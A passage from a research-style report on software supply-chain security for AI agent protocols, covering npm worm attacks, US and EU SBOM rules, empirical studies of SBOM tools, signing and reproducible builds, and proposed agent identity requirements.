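In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud began to spread through npm. When a developer installs an infected package, such a worm steals the developer's publishing credentials and uses them to infect every other package the developer can publish (Trent, 2026, *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*). Trusted publishing replaces the passwords that these worms steal with login tokens, but attackers soon found a way to steal the tokens too.

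On 11 May 2026 a related worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of web-development tools, in about six minutes. According to VentureBeat, it reached 172 packages within two days. The attack on TanStack had three stages:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. A badly configured workflow ran the proposed code with the project's own privileges before anyone had approved it.
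2. That code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of reusable files that the release workflow also used.
3. When the release workflow ran, the planted code read its login token from the machine's memory and used it to publish the packages.

Each package carried a valid attestation that named the correct repository and workflow. The security company StepSecurity, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, described these as SLSA level 3 attestations. The SLSA project disagrees, arguing that npm's provenance reaches only level 2 and that level 3 would have stopped the attack by forbidding one build from altering another's cache (SLSA, 2026). The standard does forbid this, so the defense is fair, but a client that checked only for a valid signature would have accepted the packages.

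*Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in September 2026 someone used a maintainer's account to change the source code and release workflow of `dforge-mcp`, an npm package that contains an MCP server. GitHub then correctly built and attested a malicious version, which ran hidden code when a user started the server. Better isolation would not have stopped this attack. The malicious version remained the latest for about 36 minutes, and the investigators found no evidence that it had compromised any organization. In August, *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Socket, 2026) reported ten malicious versions of another package, all with valid provenance.

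The link between a package and its repository can also fail. In October 2026 GitHub fixed a flaw in npm's trusted publishing that the security company Bloom Security had found. Spcnet.it's *npm Trusted Publishing sotto attacco* (2026) explains that npm relied on the repository's name, which someone else could claim after the owner renamed the repository. The name's new owner could then take over the package without stealing any credentials. The flaw exposed more than 1,500 packages, according to Adebayo's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (2026). A signature that ties an agent card to a web domain has a similar weakness, because domains also change owners.

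Provenance was still useful after these attacks. Investigators could use the public log to trace the malicious `dforge-mcp` release to the exact change that produced it. In *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, Martin-Jones credits attestations with helping responders reconstruct an earlier attack on Ultralytics, a popular Python package.

Preventing the attacks takes other controls. SLSA points out that TanStack's release workflow had failed its own tests, so an alert on packages from failed workflows could have caught the attack within minutes. In May 2026, npm introduced staged publishing, in which a maintainer approves a release with a second login factor before it becomes available (The Hacker News, 2026). This would stop a worm that has only a build job's token, as long as the maintainer checks each release before approving it. It also gives unpaid volunteers another task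 for every release.

### Signatures for a hosted agent

A signed agent card would offer the same tamper detection and accountability as a signed program, and revocation could work better than it does on Windows. The purchasing company has no installed copy of the invoice agent, so it could check the key's status before sending each invoice and stop as soon as the firm reported the key stolen. A2A would first have to fill the gap in its rules on revoked keys.

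Neither a signature nor a malware scan would show that the agent keeps to the €5,000 limit. A scan like Apple's would also miss any change the provider made later, much as Apple's scan missed the script that the MacSync app downloaded.

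## The history of SBOM mandates

Browser makers, operating-system companies and registries drove the spread of TLS certificates and code signing, but governments drove the spread of SBOMs by telling suppliers to disclose what was in their software. As with certificates, the questions are which claims anyone checked, who enforced the rule and who paid. The United States began in 2021 by using its power as a customer, but had withdrawn its main government-wide requirement by January 2026. The EU will make SBOMs a condition of selling most digital products from December 2027.

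### From a voluntary project to an executive order

In 2018 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, brought software makers and their customers together to agree on what a software component list, or SBOM, should contain, but it could not require anyone to produce one. After the SolarWinds attack, which reached several federal agencies, President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 in May 2021. The order called for guidance on having federal suppliers give purchasers an SBOM for each product and gave the NTIA 60 days to define the minimum contents.

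The NTIA published its minimum elements on 12 July 2021. They include seven data fields, which Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, set out with the reasons for each. For the invented PDF library in the invoice agent's SBOM, the fields might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Supplier name | Example Software Ltd |
| Component name | example-pdf-reader |
| Version | 2.4.1 |
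| Other unique identifier | pkg:pypi/example-pdf-reader@2.4.1 |
| Dependency relationship | invoice-agent includes example-pdf-reader |
| Author of the SBOM | The invoice agent's publisher |
| Timestamp | 1 July 2026, 09:00 |

The list had to cover only top-level dependencies, the components a program uses directly, with enough detail for a reader to trace the components those depend on. According to FOSSA's *CISA Releases 2026 Minimum SBOM Elements*, the document still became the reference point for later US rules on federal software and medical devices, and for SBOM tools generally.

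### Federal suppliers sign a form

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, turned the order into a purchasing policy with memorandum M-22-18 in September 2022. Before using certain third-party software, an agency had to obtain a signed self-attestation form from the software's producer. Each agency could choose to ask for an SBOM as well if the software was critical enough. The government-wide requirement that followed from the executive order was therefore self-attestation, although Bhuiyan and colleagues write that the order mandated SBOMs in federal procurement.

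The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published the form in March 2024. A company's chief executive or a designated employee had to sign it to confirm that the company built its software in secure environments, made a good-faith effort to use trusted sources, recorded where components came from and checked for vulnerabilities. A second memorandum, M-23-16, had already postponed the deadlines, so agencies had until June 2024 to collect forms for critical software and until September for the rest. Anyone who knowingly signed a false form risked prosecution. Agencies could ask for supporting evidence but did not have to.

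Suppliers vouched for their own working practices. Agencies enforced the rule by refusing to use software without a form, and suppliers paid for the paperwork.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden ordered a stronger attestation requirement. Suppliers would have had to submit machine-readable attestations and supporting evidence, and CISA would have checked a sample. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the general rulebook for federal contracts, would have made this binding. President Trump withdrew the plan in June 2025, before anyone had tried it. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) reports that many in the industry took this as a sign that the new administration disliked the attestation form.

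### Why the rule was softened

On 23 January 2026 OMB's director, Russell Vought, rescinded both memoranda. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) objected to "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". He also argued that the policy had distracted agencies from working out requirements suited to their own needs and had ignored insecure hardware.

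"Unproven" fairly describes a system in which suppliers vouched for themselves and agencies seldom had to look further. But the full requirement had been in force for only about 16 months, a short time to prove anything, and Vought's memorandum gives no figures for the requirement's costs or its effect on security. The objection about compliance is also weaker against the version that Trump withdrew, because CISA would have checked some of the forms against evidence.

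Each agency must now keep an inventory of its software and hardware and set its own assurance policy. It may still use the form, and its contracts may require an SBOM on request. For a cloud platform, the memorandum advises agencies to request an SBOM of "the runtime production environment", meaning the software that is running. That is the right SBOM to request for a hosted agent, although the provider would still be the one supplying it.

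Some federal customers still demand component lists. Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025) says that companies interested in Golden Dome, the planned US missile-defense system, will need them for their whole supply chain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) describes the rescission as a move away from a standardized approach. A supplier with ten federal customers could face ten sets of demands instead of one, so the rescission may not reduce its burden.

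In July 2026, CISA and 17 partner agencies in the US and abroad replaced the NTIA's list with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which expands the seven data fields to 17. The additions include a signature, a hash of each component and the name of the tool that generated the SBOM. An SBOM should now also cover transitive dependencies, the components that other components depend on. The document creates no new requirements, so the US still has no general duty to supply an SBOM.

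### Medical devices and the Cyber Resilience Act

Under two other laws, regulators enforce SBOM rules. Since March 2023, makers of medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet have had to include an SBOM when they apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell those devices. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers a much wider range of products, from baby monitors to accounting programs.

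| | US federal purchasing | US medical devices | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBOM duty | No general duty, though an agency may ask for one in a contract | List commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components | Cover at least the top-level dependencies |
| Who may see it | The agency that asked | The FDA, whose guidance also recommends giving it to users | Market surveillance authorities, on request |
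| Key date | Self-attestation duty ended on 23 January 2026 | In force since March 2023 | In force from 11 December 2027 |
| Main sanction | Whatever the contract provides | The FDA can refuse to let the device go on sale | Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The medical device rule is the easiest to enforce, because a manufacturer needs the FDA's permission before it can sell a device. The FDA can reject an application that has no SBOM, which gives it the kind of power over manufacturers that browser makers have over websites. Under the CRA, most manufacturers will instead assess their own products, and the authorities can inspect them later. This is close to self-attestation, but with large fines for getting it wrong.

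The CRA gives customers little direct access to SBOMs. BSI (2024), Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, explained shortly before the law's adoption that a manufacturer must maintain the SBOM and use it internally to manage vulnerabilities, but does not have to publish it. A company that buys accounting software therefore has no right under the CRA to search the SBOM when researchers discover a new flaw, and must rely on the manufacturer to do so. An agent protocol that required SBOMs would presumably make them available to clients, so the EU law will provide only limited evidence of what clients would do with them.

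Part of the CRA already applies. European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced that reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026. Under the deadlines in ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must do the following:

1. Send an early warning within 24 hours.
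2. Send a fuller notification, with a first assessment, within 72 hours.
3. Send a final report no later than 14 days after a fix is available.

Manufacturers report severe security incidents in the same first two steps, with a final report due a month after the second. The reports go to national response teams and ENISA. These reporting duties began 15 months before the duty to draw up an SBOM, although a manufacturer needs to know its product's components to tell whether a flaw in one of them affects the product. The deadlines run only from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation, so one that keeps poor records may report long after the exploitation began without missing a deadline.

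The CRA would probably not cover the invoice agent. It applies to products, and covers online services mainly when a product needs them to work. A provider that sells access to a hosted agent and supplies no software to install would most likely fall outside it. The act would cover an MCP server that a company sells for customers to install on their own machines.

### Why tools disagree about the same software

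Most suppliers generate SBOMs by running a tool over their code, and different tools can produce very different lists. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites an earlier test in which nine tools examined the same application and reported between 17 and 332 vulnerable dependencies. Differences in the component lists explain only part of that range, because the tools also used different vulnerability databases.

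In *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran six tools on 3,287 GitHub projects and compared the resulting package lists. The tools agreed on only 8–13% of packages on average, depending on the programming language. When the researchers repeated the test a year later with newer versions of the tools, the main problems remained, and some tools' new lists differed considerably from their earlier ones.

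Much of the disagreement has an ordinary cause. Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, gave three popular tools the lock files of more than 3,000 projects. A lock file records the exact version of every package that an installation would use. The researchers measured what share of those packages each tool listed:

| Tool | JavaScript projects | Rust projects |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% |
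| Syft | 43.8% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% |

Syft and Trivy scored poorly on JavaScript mainly because they leave out development dependencies, the packages that programmers use for tasks such as testing and that customers never receive. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages used in the finished program and none of the 4,930 used in development:

```text
packages listed / packages in the lock file
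    = 2,249 / (2,249 + 4,930)
    ≈ 31%
```

That list covers what customers run but omits many of the packages an attacker could use to break into the developers' machines, as the npm worms did. Syft also doesn't apply its rule consistently, since it included both kinds of package in projects that use a different package manager. The SBOM formats specify how to describe a component but not which components to include, so Prado and colleagues argue that better tools alone cannot fix the problem. The standards would have to define which components belong in an SBOM.

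Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou are more optimistic in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025). They found that Syft and Trivy produced identical lists from lock files in Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP projects, with every package and version correct. Because the lock files were both the tools' input and the standard for checking their output, this shows that the tools copied the files faithfully, but not that the files matched the software anyone was running. Prado and colleagues also found gaps in the Rust lists from a slightly later version of Trivy, so even this method does not always give a complete result.

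In tests by Prado and colleagues, Syft and Trivy produced an empty SBOM when a project had no lock file. Many projects have no lock file, and Zhou and colleagues could automatically generate one for 96% of the Rust projects that lacked it but only 19% of the Python ones. An agent catalogue that checked only whether each provider had attached an SBOM in the right format could therefore accept one that lists no components.

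### Audits against the minimum elements

GitHub can generate an SBOM for a project automatically. Bhuiyan and colleagues checked 10,000 of these SBOMs, from popular projects in ten programming languages, against the NTIA's seven fields and found that none met the minimum.

One field caused the entire failure. GitHub never filled in the supplier's name, though nearly everything else was present. Many open-source packages have no obvious supplier, and CISA replaced the field with "component producer" in 2026 because the old term had proved ambiguous. Still, in the study by Wang and colleagues, Microsoft's tool filled in the supplier for 62–93% of packages, depending on the language.

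Missing versions matter more, since known flaws usually affect only some versions of a component. Every top-level dependency had a version in 98.8% of the Swift lists, but in only 41.4% of the Java lists and 29.9% of the Python ones. For transitive dependencies the figure was 100% in every language, but only because GitHub's tool leaves out the dependencies of any package that has no version.

Wang and colleagues found a similar problem with compliance checks. All six tools filled in every field that the SBOM formats require, but those fields mostly describe the document itself, such as its format version. The researchers call this an "illusion of completeness". When they checked 100 Python projects by hand, the tools gave the right license for fewer than 20% of packages.

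These audits cover lists that researchers generated from open-source projects. Those that manufacturers send to the FDA are mostly private and may be better, since the agency can reject them. The audits still make it hard to accept CISA's statement that, thanks to better technology, "recipients can expect SBOM data to be accurate". In the same document, CISA leaves methods for confirming accuracy out of scope, and a signature on an SBOM or an agent card doesn't ensure that its contents are correct.

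### Alerts about flaws that cannot be reached

Even a perfect list is useful only if someone can act on the results of searching it. Zhou and colleagues ran two popular vulnerability scanners on the accurate lists from their first experiment, then chose 16 projects and checked by hand whether each reported flaw affected the project.

```text
alerts:       113
confirmed:      9
false alarms: 104

104 / 113 ≈ 92%
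```

All nine real flaws were in four of the 16 projects. The scanners match only names and versions, so most of the other alerts concerned code that the projects never used.

The sample is small and includes only open-source projects in four languages, so 92% is not a reliable estimate for commercial software. An unused function may also become a problem after the next update. But the SBOMs in this test were correct, so more accurate ones would not have removed the false alarms. Staff who find nothing behind nine out of ten alerts may well stop reading them.

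The researchers suggest automatically checking which functions a program calls, and report that this removed 61.9% of the false alarms. The check requires the source code, and public databases often do not list which function contains a flaw. A customer without the source can use a VEX statement, a machine-readable notice in which the supplier says whether a flaw affects its product. Zhou and colleagues point out that VEX is only a communication format, and that it moves the work of investigating to the supplier. It also brings back the original problem, because a supplier's statement that a flaw does not affect its agent is another claim the customer has to take on trust.

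### What Log4Shell shows

Supporters of SBOMs often cite Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j that became public in December 2021. An attacker could take over a vulnerable server by getting it to log a short piece of text. Thousands of products contained Log4j, often because another component depended on it, and many organizations did not know where they were running it. The US Cyber Safety Review Board later reported that one federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response.

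An organization with good SBOMs could have searched them for Log4j and started with the systems that matched. False alarms matter much less here because a flaw this dangerous justifies checking every match. CISA says that SBOMs significantly improve response times but offers no measurements. A fair test would compare organizations with and without SBOMs and account for the likelihood that those with SBOMs also have better security teams. Few organizations had SBOMs in 2021, so Log4Shell is better evidence of the harm from not knowing one's components than of how much time SBOMs save.

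Log4j also shows why the quality of an SBOM matters. An SBOM could meet the NTIA's minimum by listing only top-level dependencies, so it could omit Log4j when another component had brought it in. The CRA sets the same minimum depth. GitHub's tool would also miss Log4j if the component that depended on it had no version, and Java was one of the two languages where versions were most often missing.

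CISA wants recipients of an SBOM to be able to conclude that a flaw in a component does not affect them if the SBOM doesn't list that component. This requires much more of an SBOM than confirming that a component is present. An incomplete SBOM is still useful to a company that finds Log4j in it, but a company that doesn't find it may wrongly decide that it is safe, and could end up worse off than if it had no SBOM and had asked the supplier.

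### Minimum elements for AI systems

In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, working with the European Commission, published a list of minimum elements for AI systems. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) intends these to be used alongside an ordinary SBOM, and groups them into seven clusters:

| Cluster | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Who made the list, when, and with which tool |
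| System | Components, data flows, intended use |
| Models | Name, version, producer, hash, training methods |
| Datasets | Origin, content, sensitivity, license |
| Infrastructure | Supporting software and hardware |
| Security | Access controls, defenses against hidden instructions |
| Performance | Security test results, uptime |

Such a list would name the invoice agent's model and the outside services the agent calls, and the section on data flows could show where invoices go. The company could use the model's name to look up test results like Gray Swan's.

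The list would be less useful for the agent's three claims. If the agent uses another company's closed model, the guidance allows the agent's publisher to write "unknown" for the model's hash. The list has no element for the system prompt, which may contain the €5,000 limit. The publisher could mention the limit among its security controls, but this would add nothing to the same sentence on the agent card. The working group considered an element for how much an AI system can decide by itself, which it thought might become more relevant with AI agents. It left the element out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy through their own safety rules.

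The guidance is voluntary, but Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests it could help companies meet some of their duties under the EU AI Act. The working group says a list is not enough to improve security and has to be connected to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

Hosted services make that connection harder, because a provider may change its software many times a day. CISA warns that a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm the provider and its customers, and suggests offering snapshots through an interface that software can query. The purchasing agent could fetch a snapshot before each batch of invoices and search it for known flaws. Someone at the company would still have to decide beforehand which results should stop the payments.

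## What compliance costs: surveys, interviews and build measurements

A provider that had to sign its agent card, publish an SBOM and make its builds reproducible would mostly pay for staff time to learn the tools, set them up and fix what breaks. Certificates are now cheap or free, and the checks take milliseconds. Researchers have surveyed and interviewed people who do this work for ordinary software, mostly security specialists and open-source developers. Their answers apply only indirectly to publishers of agents and MCP servers, who may know less about security.

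### SBOMs that few customers read

Xia, Bi and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 practitioners from 13 organizations for *An Empirical Study on Software Bill of Materials* and drew 26 statements from their answers. They then asked 65 survey respondents in 15 countries whether they agreed with each statement.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The benefits of SBOMs outweigh the costs | 86.2% | 7.7% |
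| Third-party components do not come with SBOMs | 83.1% | 13.8% |
| SBOMs for proprietary software need access control | 76.9% | 13.8% |
| Very few tools exist for using SBOMs | 75.4% | 12.3% |
| SBOM tools can be hard to use | 64.6% | 18.5% |
| Attackers can take advantage of the information in SBOMs | 63.1% | 20.0% |

The first row is weak evidence that an SBOM requirement would pay for itself. The researchers excluded people who were unfamiliar with SBOMs, and those who work with them probably think better of them than most. The respondents were also giving opinions, since nobody had compared their companies' spending on SBOMs with the losses avoided. One interviewee justified the cost by citing the SolarWinds attack, which they said had cost $800 million. But a list of components would probably not have revealed malicious code that attackers had added to SolarWinds' own program. Surveys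 are much better evidence about obstacles, because people who use a tool know whether it is hard to use.

Weak incentives are one of those obstacles. For *BOMs Away! Inside the Minds of Stakeholders*, Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2023) invited more than 4,400 people to take surveys. They got 150 valid responses, 84 of them from people familiar with SBOMs, and interviewed eight of the respondents. Participants said that companies selling finished products face most of the pressure to supply SBOMs, while the open-source projects whose code they use have little reason to make them. Companies therefore have to list their suppliers' components themselves, and may miss some. Of 22 contributors to critical open-source projects, nine were unfamiliar with SBOMs and seven knew of them but had not adopted them. Among 20 AI developers and researchers, 85% knew of no tool for making an AI bill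 of materials, though such tools have become more common since.

Customers have not asked for SBOMs much either. One of the people Stalnaker and colleagues interviewed imagined every supplier providing an accurate SBOM overnight and asked, "what are you going to do with this?" Two years later, *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025) listed producing SBOMs, provenance and attestations among the least-adopted security tasks, and reported that organizations were not yet using the ones they received. In the earlier survey, 20 of the 31 SBOM users did read them at least weekly, but the researchers had looked for participants on SBOM mailing lists and in SBOM projects.

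When customers don't read SBOMs, suppliers have little reason to make good ones. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), a report on a meeting about government supply chains, repeats a complaint from earlier industry meetings that companies do only the minimum needed to comply. But one participant predicted that companies would update old components to avoid the embarrassment of listing them. If that happened, a requirement could do some good even if only a few customers read the lists.

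Many practitioners also worry about what an SBOM reveals. The usual reply is that a skilled attacker can work out what a program contains without a list. That is a good reply for software that customers install, but a weaker one for the hosted invoice agent, whose program outsiders never see. The provider could show its SBOM only to logged-in clients, which fits survey respondents' preference for access control.

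It is also hard to decide how severely to treat mistakes. The one legal practitioner in the study by Stalnaker and colleagues warned that suppliers would be afraid to make SBOMs if they had to certify them as complete. But leniency has risks too. An interviewee told Xia and colleagues that a release engineer might change an SBOM at the last minute to keep the customer from rejecting the product.

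Customers would probably pay for some of this work. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, cites interviews in which software vendors expected to pass the cost of SBOMs on to their customers. It also reports that many organizations see SBOMs as an open-ended expense with little direct return.

### Signing keys and unchecked signatures

The most common complaint about signing is key management. For *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security*, Kalu, Singla and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 security practitioners at 13 organizations. Ten of them reported problems with key management, which includes creating keys, protecting the private ones and getting the public ones to whoever needs them. Six had trouble fitting signing into their existing systems, and five said engineers lacked the expertise to set it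 up. One company had to sign hundreds of packaged applications a day, which took "a pretty significant engineering effort".

All 18 practitioners said their organizations signed their final products, but only three reported checking any signatures on outside components. One practitioner knew of no customer who verified the company's signatures. Another said that probably not much would happen if a colleague stopped signing code changes. These companies were paying for signatures that gave them little protection, because an attacker's unsigned or wrongly signed file would often have gone unnoticed.

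The interviews also suggest that platform requirements influence signing more than regulations do. Government regulations and industry standards had no direct effect on whether these organizations adopted signing, although they did encourage the use of SBOMs. One practitioner's company signed its programs largely because the platforms that ran them would otherwise block them. Among package registries, signing was likewise nearly universal on Maven Central, which required it, and rare elsewhere. Agent publishers would probably also sign their cards if catalogues or clients rejected unsigned ones.

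Sigstore's short-lived keys remove much of the work of managing keys. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (Kalu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 17 interviews about the service, in which eight participants praised its ease of use. One said signing takes one command and verifying takes another.

Large companies had more trouble with Sigstore. Some needed more signatures than the free public service allowed, and others did not want a public log to reveal details of their internal software. A company can run its own copy, but participants complained about poor instructions and infrastructure costs, and only two had managed it. Sigstore therefore suits individual developers who publish their work openly better than large companies with private software.

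The two signing studies appear to draw on the same interviews, since their participants' job descriptions match almost line for line, so they are not independent evidence. The researchers surveyed Sigstore users to find out how widespread the opinions about it were, but after five months they had only seven usable responses. "Ten of 18" therefore shows that key management is a common complaint among experts, but it is a poor estimate of how many companies struggle with it.

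### Why people make builds reproducible

Fourné, Wermke and colleagues, in *It’s like flossing your teeth*, interviewed 24 developers in 2022, nearly all of them recruited through the Reproducible Builds project's mailing list and annual meeting. For 18 of them, the main motive was better software. One worked at a company where small mistakes in the build process could stop about 500 people from building anything for half a day:

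```text
500 people × 0.5 days = 250 working days lost per failure
```

A company with that problem might make its builds reproducible even if it had no interest in security. Ten developers also mentioned slow builds, which reproducibility can speed up by letting a company safely reuse earlier results.

Examples of the security benefit were harder to find. Of the 24 people asked, 23 could not name a security incident connected with reproducible builds. The other had rebuilt a published package and found that the original contained the password for its developer's signing key. This may only be because few people were rebuilding software and comparing the results, but the shortage of examples makes the expense harder to justify to a manager.

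Thirteen developers gave reasons against the work, including its difficulty and a lack of support from their organizations. They described most of the technical problems, such as timestamps and file paths, as simple but repetitive. Getting other projects to accept the fixes could be harder, and one developer said the most common response was silence. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) reported that industry opinion was still divided. Some participants at that meeting saw no value in getting the same output twice and preferred build provenance.

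### Measured rates in NixOS and Debian

The strongest evidence that reproducible builds are practical comes from two large collections of open-source software. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) studied the collection behind NixOS, a Linux-based operating system. They rebuilt every package in 17 snapshots from 2017 to 2023 and compared the results with the originals. Apart from a sharp drop in 2020, between 69% and 91% of the packages in each snapshot were identical to the originals, and the share generally rose over time.

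The rebuilding itself was cheap:

```text
14,296 hours of build time / 709,816 builds
    ≈ 0.02 hours
    ≈ 73 seconds per build
```

Some builds took much longer than this average, and the researchers downloaded each package's dependencies prebuilt instead of building them. Even so, computing time is unlikely to deter many publishers.

Most package maintainers also did little deliberate work on reproducibility. Malka and colleagues examined 100 randomly chosen changes that had made a package reproducible. They found no mention of reproducibility in 93 cases, and 76 of the changes were routine updates. Maintainers often benefited from improvements others had made to the software or a shared tool. The most effective single change fixed 3,052 packages.

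An update to a shared tool can also make many packages unreproducible at once. In 2020 an update to pip, which installs Python packages, cut the share of reproducible Python packages in NixOS by almost 90 percentage points, to 6%. The share had recovered to 98% by April 2023. For Haskell packages it stayed near 60% throughout the study because of a long-standing problem in the compiler. A developer's costs therefore depend heavily on the choice of language and tools, and a publisher could fall out of compliance without changing its own code.

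Python's high rate is encouraging for MCP, since many of its servers use Python. But NixOS builds every package in its own controlled environment. *SoK* (2025), a review of reproducibility in scripting languages, reports that someone who tries to reproduce a package from a public registry may not have the right build tool or may be unable to tell which version of the source code it came from.

Debian, another version of Linux, has gone further by requiring reproducibility. In May 2026 its release team began keeping new packages out of "testing", the collection that becomes the next release, if outsiders cannot reproduce them. It also blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). Over 98% of packages already passed at that point, with 23,728 reproduced, according to Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*.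 The rule therefore affected few existing packages, and a maintainer who cannot fix one can request an exception.

Debian's progress looks faster than it was. In Reproducible Builds' *Supporter spotlight* (2026), the developer Jochen Sprickerhof says the service behind the rule could reproduce only about 33% of packages when it started in 2024. Most of the failures came from the rebuilding system rather than the packages, particularly from its incomplete index of the old compilers and libraries it needed. Importing the missing data took more than two months. An older Debian test had reported 95.5% before the new service existed, but the figures are not comparable. Gevers explains in a follow-up, *Re: bits from the release team* (2026), that the older test is a stress test, while the new one checks whether outsiders can reproduce the programs Debian actually distributes.

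In September 2026, more than 650 packages still failed, and Sprickerhof expected some of them to need a lot of work. He watches for packages that stop being reproducible and supplies fixes, so the maintainers don't have to do everything themselves. Agent publishers have no comparable service to rebuild their software and help them with failures. If a protocol required reproducible builds without such a service, each publisher would have to do the work that Debian's specialists do for thousands of packages.

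### Formal proof after seL4

The classic example of how much work formal proof takes is seL4, a small operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware. In 2009 its developers completed a machine-checked proof that its 8,700 lines of C code met their specification. The proof took about 20 person-years, including nine spent on tools and methods that later projects could reuse, while designing and writing the kernel had taken about two. The team estimated that it could verify a similar kernel in about six.

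The code that enforces the €5,000 limit could be much shorter. If it had 100 lines and took as much effort per line as seL4, the proof would take:

```text
first project:   100 × 20 / 8,700 ≈ 0.23 person-years, or 12 weeks
second project:  100 × 6 / 8,700  ≈ 0.07 person-years, or 4 weeks
```

These estimates are probably too high, because a payment check should be easier to verify than a kernel, which has to manage memory and hardware. They also predate AI systems that can write machine-checked proofs, which might make the proof itself far less expensive for the provider. Most of the remaining work would then be deciding what to prove, such as whether the limit applies to each payment or each invoice.

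### A lone developer and a large vendor

Much of the work of compliance doesn't grow with a publisher's size, so it burdens small publishers most. Suppose a protocol required a signature, an SBOM and a reproducible build for every agent or tool server. The hours in this example are assumptions meant to show how the work scales.

A lone developer spends five hours a week, or 260 hours a year, maintaining one MCP server. Learning the rules and setting up the tools takes 40 hours. A large vendor has 500 agents and 300 developers, who each work 1,600 hours a year. Its set-up takes 2,000 hours because it runs a private signing service and has to coordinate many teams. Both then spend four hours on each agent or server.

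```text
lone developer:  40 + (1 × 4)           = 44 hours
                 44 / 260               ≈ 17% of the year's work

large vendor:    2,000 + (500 × 4)      = 4,000 hours
                 4,000 / (300 × 1,600)  ≈ 0.8% of the year's work
```

The vendor spends about 90 times as many hours in total as the lone developer, but the requirement takes up about 20 times as large a share of the developer's year. Remote attestation or a formal proof would add hours for both.

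The lone developer's result depends mainly on the 40 hours of set-up. If a registry or hosting platform automated all but two hours of that, the total would fall to six hours, or about 2% of the developer's year. PyPI already automates the signing part.

Without that help, some small publishers might give up on signing, or stop publishing altogether. One practitioner told Kalu and colleagues that people now understand the value of signing much better, but that many smaller teams have decided they cannot manage it as the methods have become more sophisticated.

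## Proposed requirements for agent protocols and the arguments over them

How much a requirement burdens a small publisher depends partly on what happens to agents that don't meet it. If an agent card violates the specification because it is unsigned, the provider might lose no customers, or the agent might be excluded from the only catalogue that buyers search.

### Six forms a requirement could take

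Suppose the rule is that an agent must prove who published it. The rule could take any of these forms:

| Form | Who enforces it | What happens to an agent without proof |
|---|---|---|
| MUST for every agent | Each client | It violates the specification, but clients may still use it |
| MUST for sensitive tasks | The client handing over the task | It can still get harmless work, but not payments |
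| Optional extension | Nobody, unless a client or provider insists | It carries on as before |
| Condition of registry listing | The registry's operator | It loses its listing, though clients that know its address can still use it |
| Client's default policy | The company that makes the client | It loses that client's users, except those who change the setting |
| Purchasing rule or law | The buyer or a regulator | Its provider loses the contract or faces a penalty |

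A client's default policy can be much stronger than a MUST in the specification, and it requires no change to the protocol, as browser makers showed with TLS certificates. Laws can be stronger still, but they may not apply to every agent. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, for example, would probably not cover the hosted invoice agent.

A rule for sensitive tasks needs a way to decide which tasks are sensitive. An attacker would describe its agent as harmless, so the client should judge sensitivity by what it is handing over, such as bank details or a payment credential. Lotfi and colleagues proposed this kind of fix for false skill claims. The Box Commons made a broader request to NIST, the US standards agency, in *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It wants behavioral safety credentials to count in decisions about what an agent may do, because an agent can log in correctly,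 stay within its authority and still cause serious harm.

### Internet-Drafts on agent identity

Several proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF. An individual draft carries no IETF endorsement and expires after six months unless its author updates it.

Fane (2026), in *OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)*, proposes one of the most complete systems, in a draft that expires on 23 January 2027. Each agent has a key pair and proves its identity by signing a random challenge. An identity provider also gives the agent a trust score from 0 to 1, based on nine factors that the agent cannot report about itself. The success rate of signature checks counts for 25% of the score, and uptime for 15%. Consistency of behavior counts for only 3%, so an agent could change completely and keep a very high score:

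```text
all other factors perfect, consistency of behavior = 0:
    1 − 0.03 = 0.97

minimum for the highest trust level: 0.90
```

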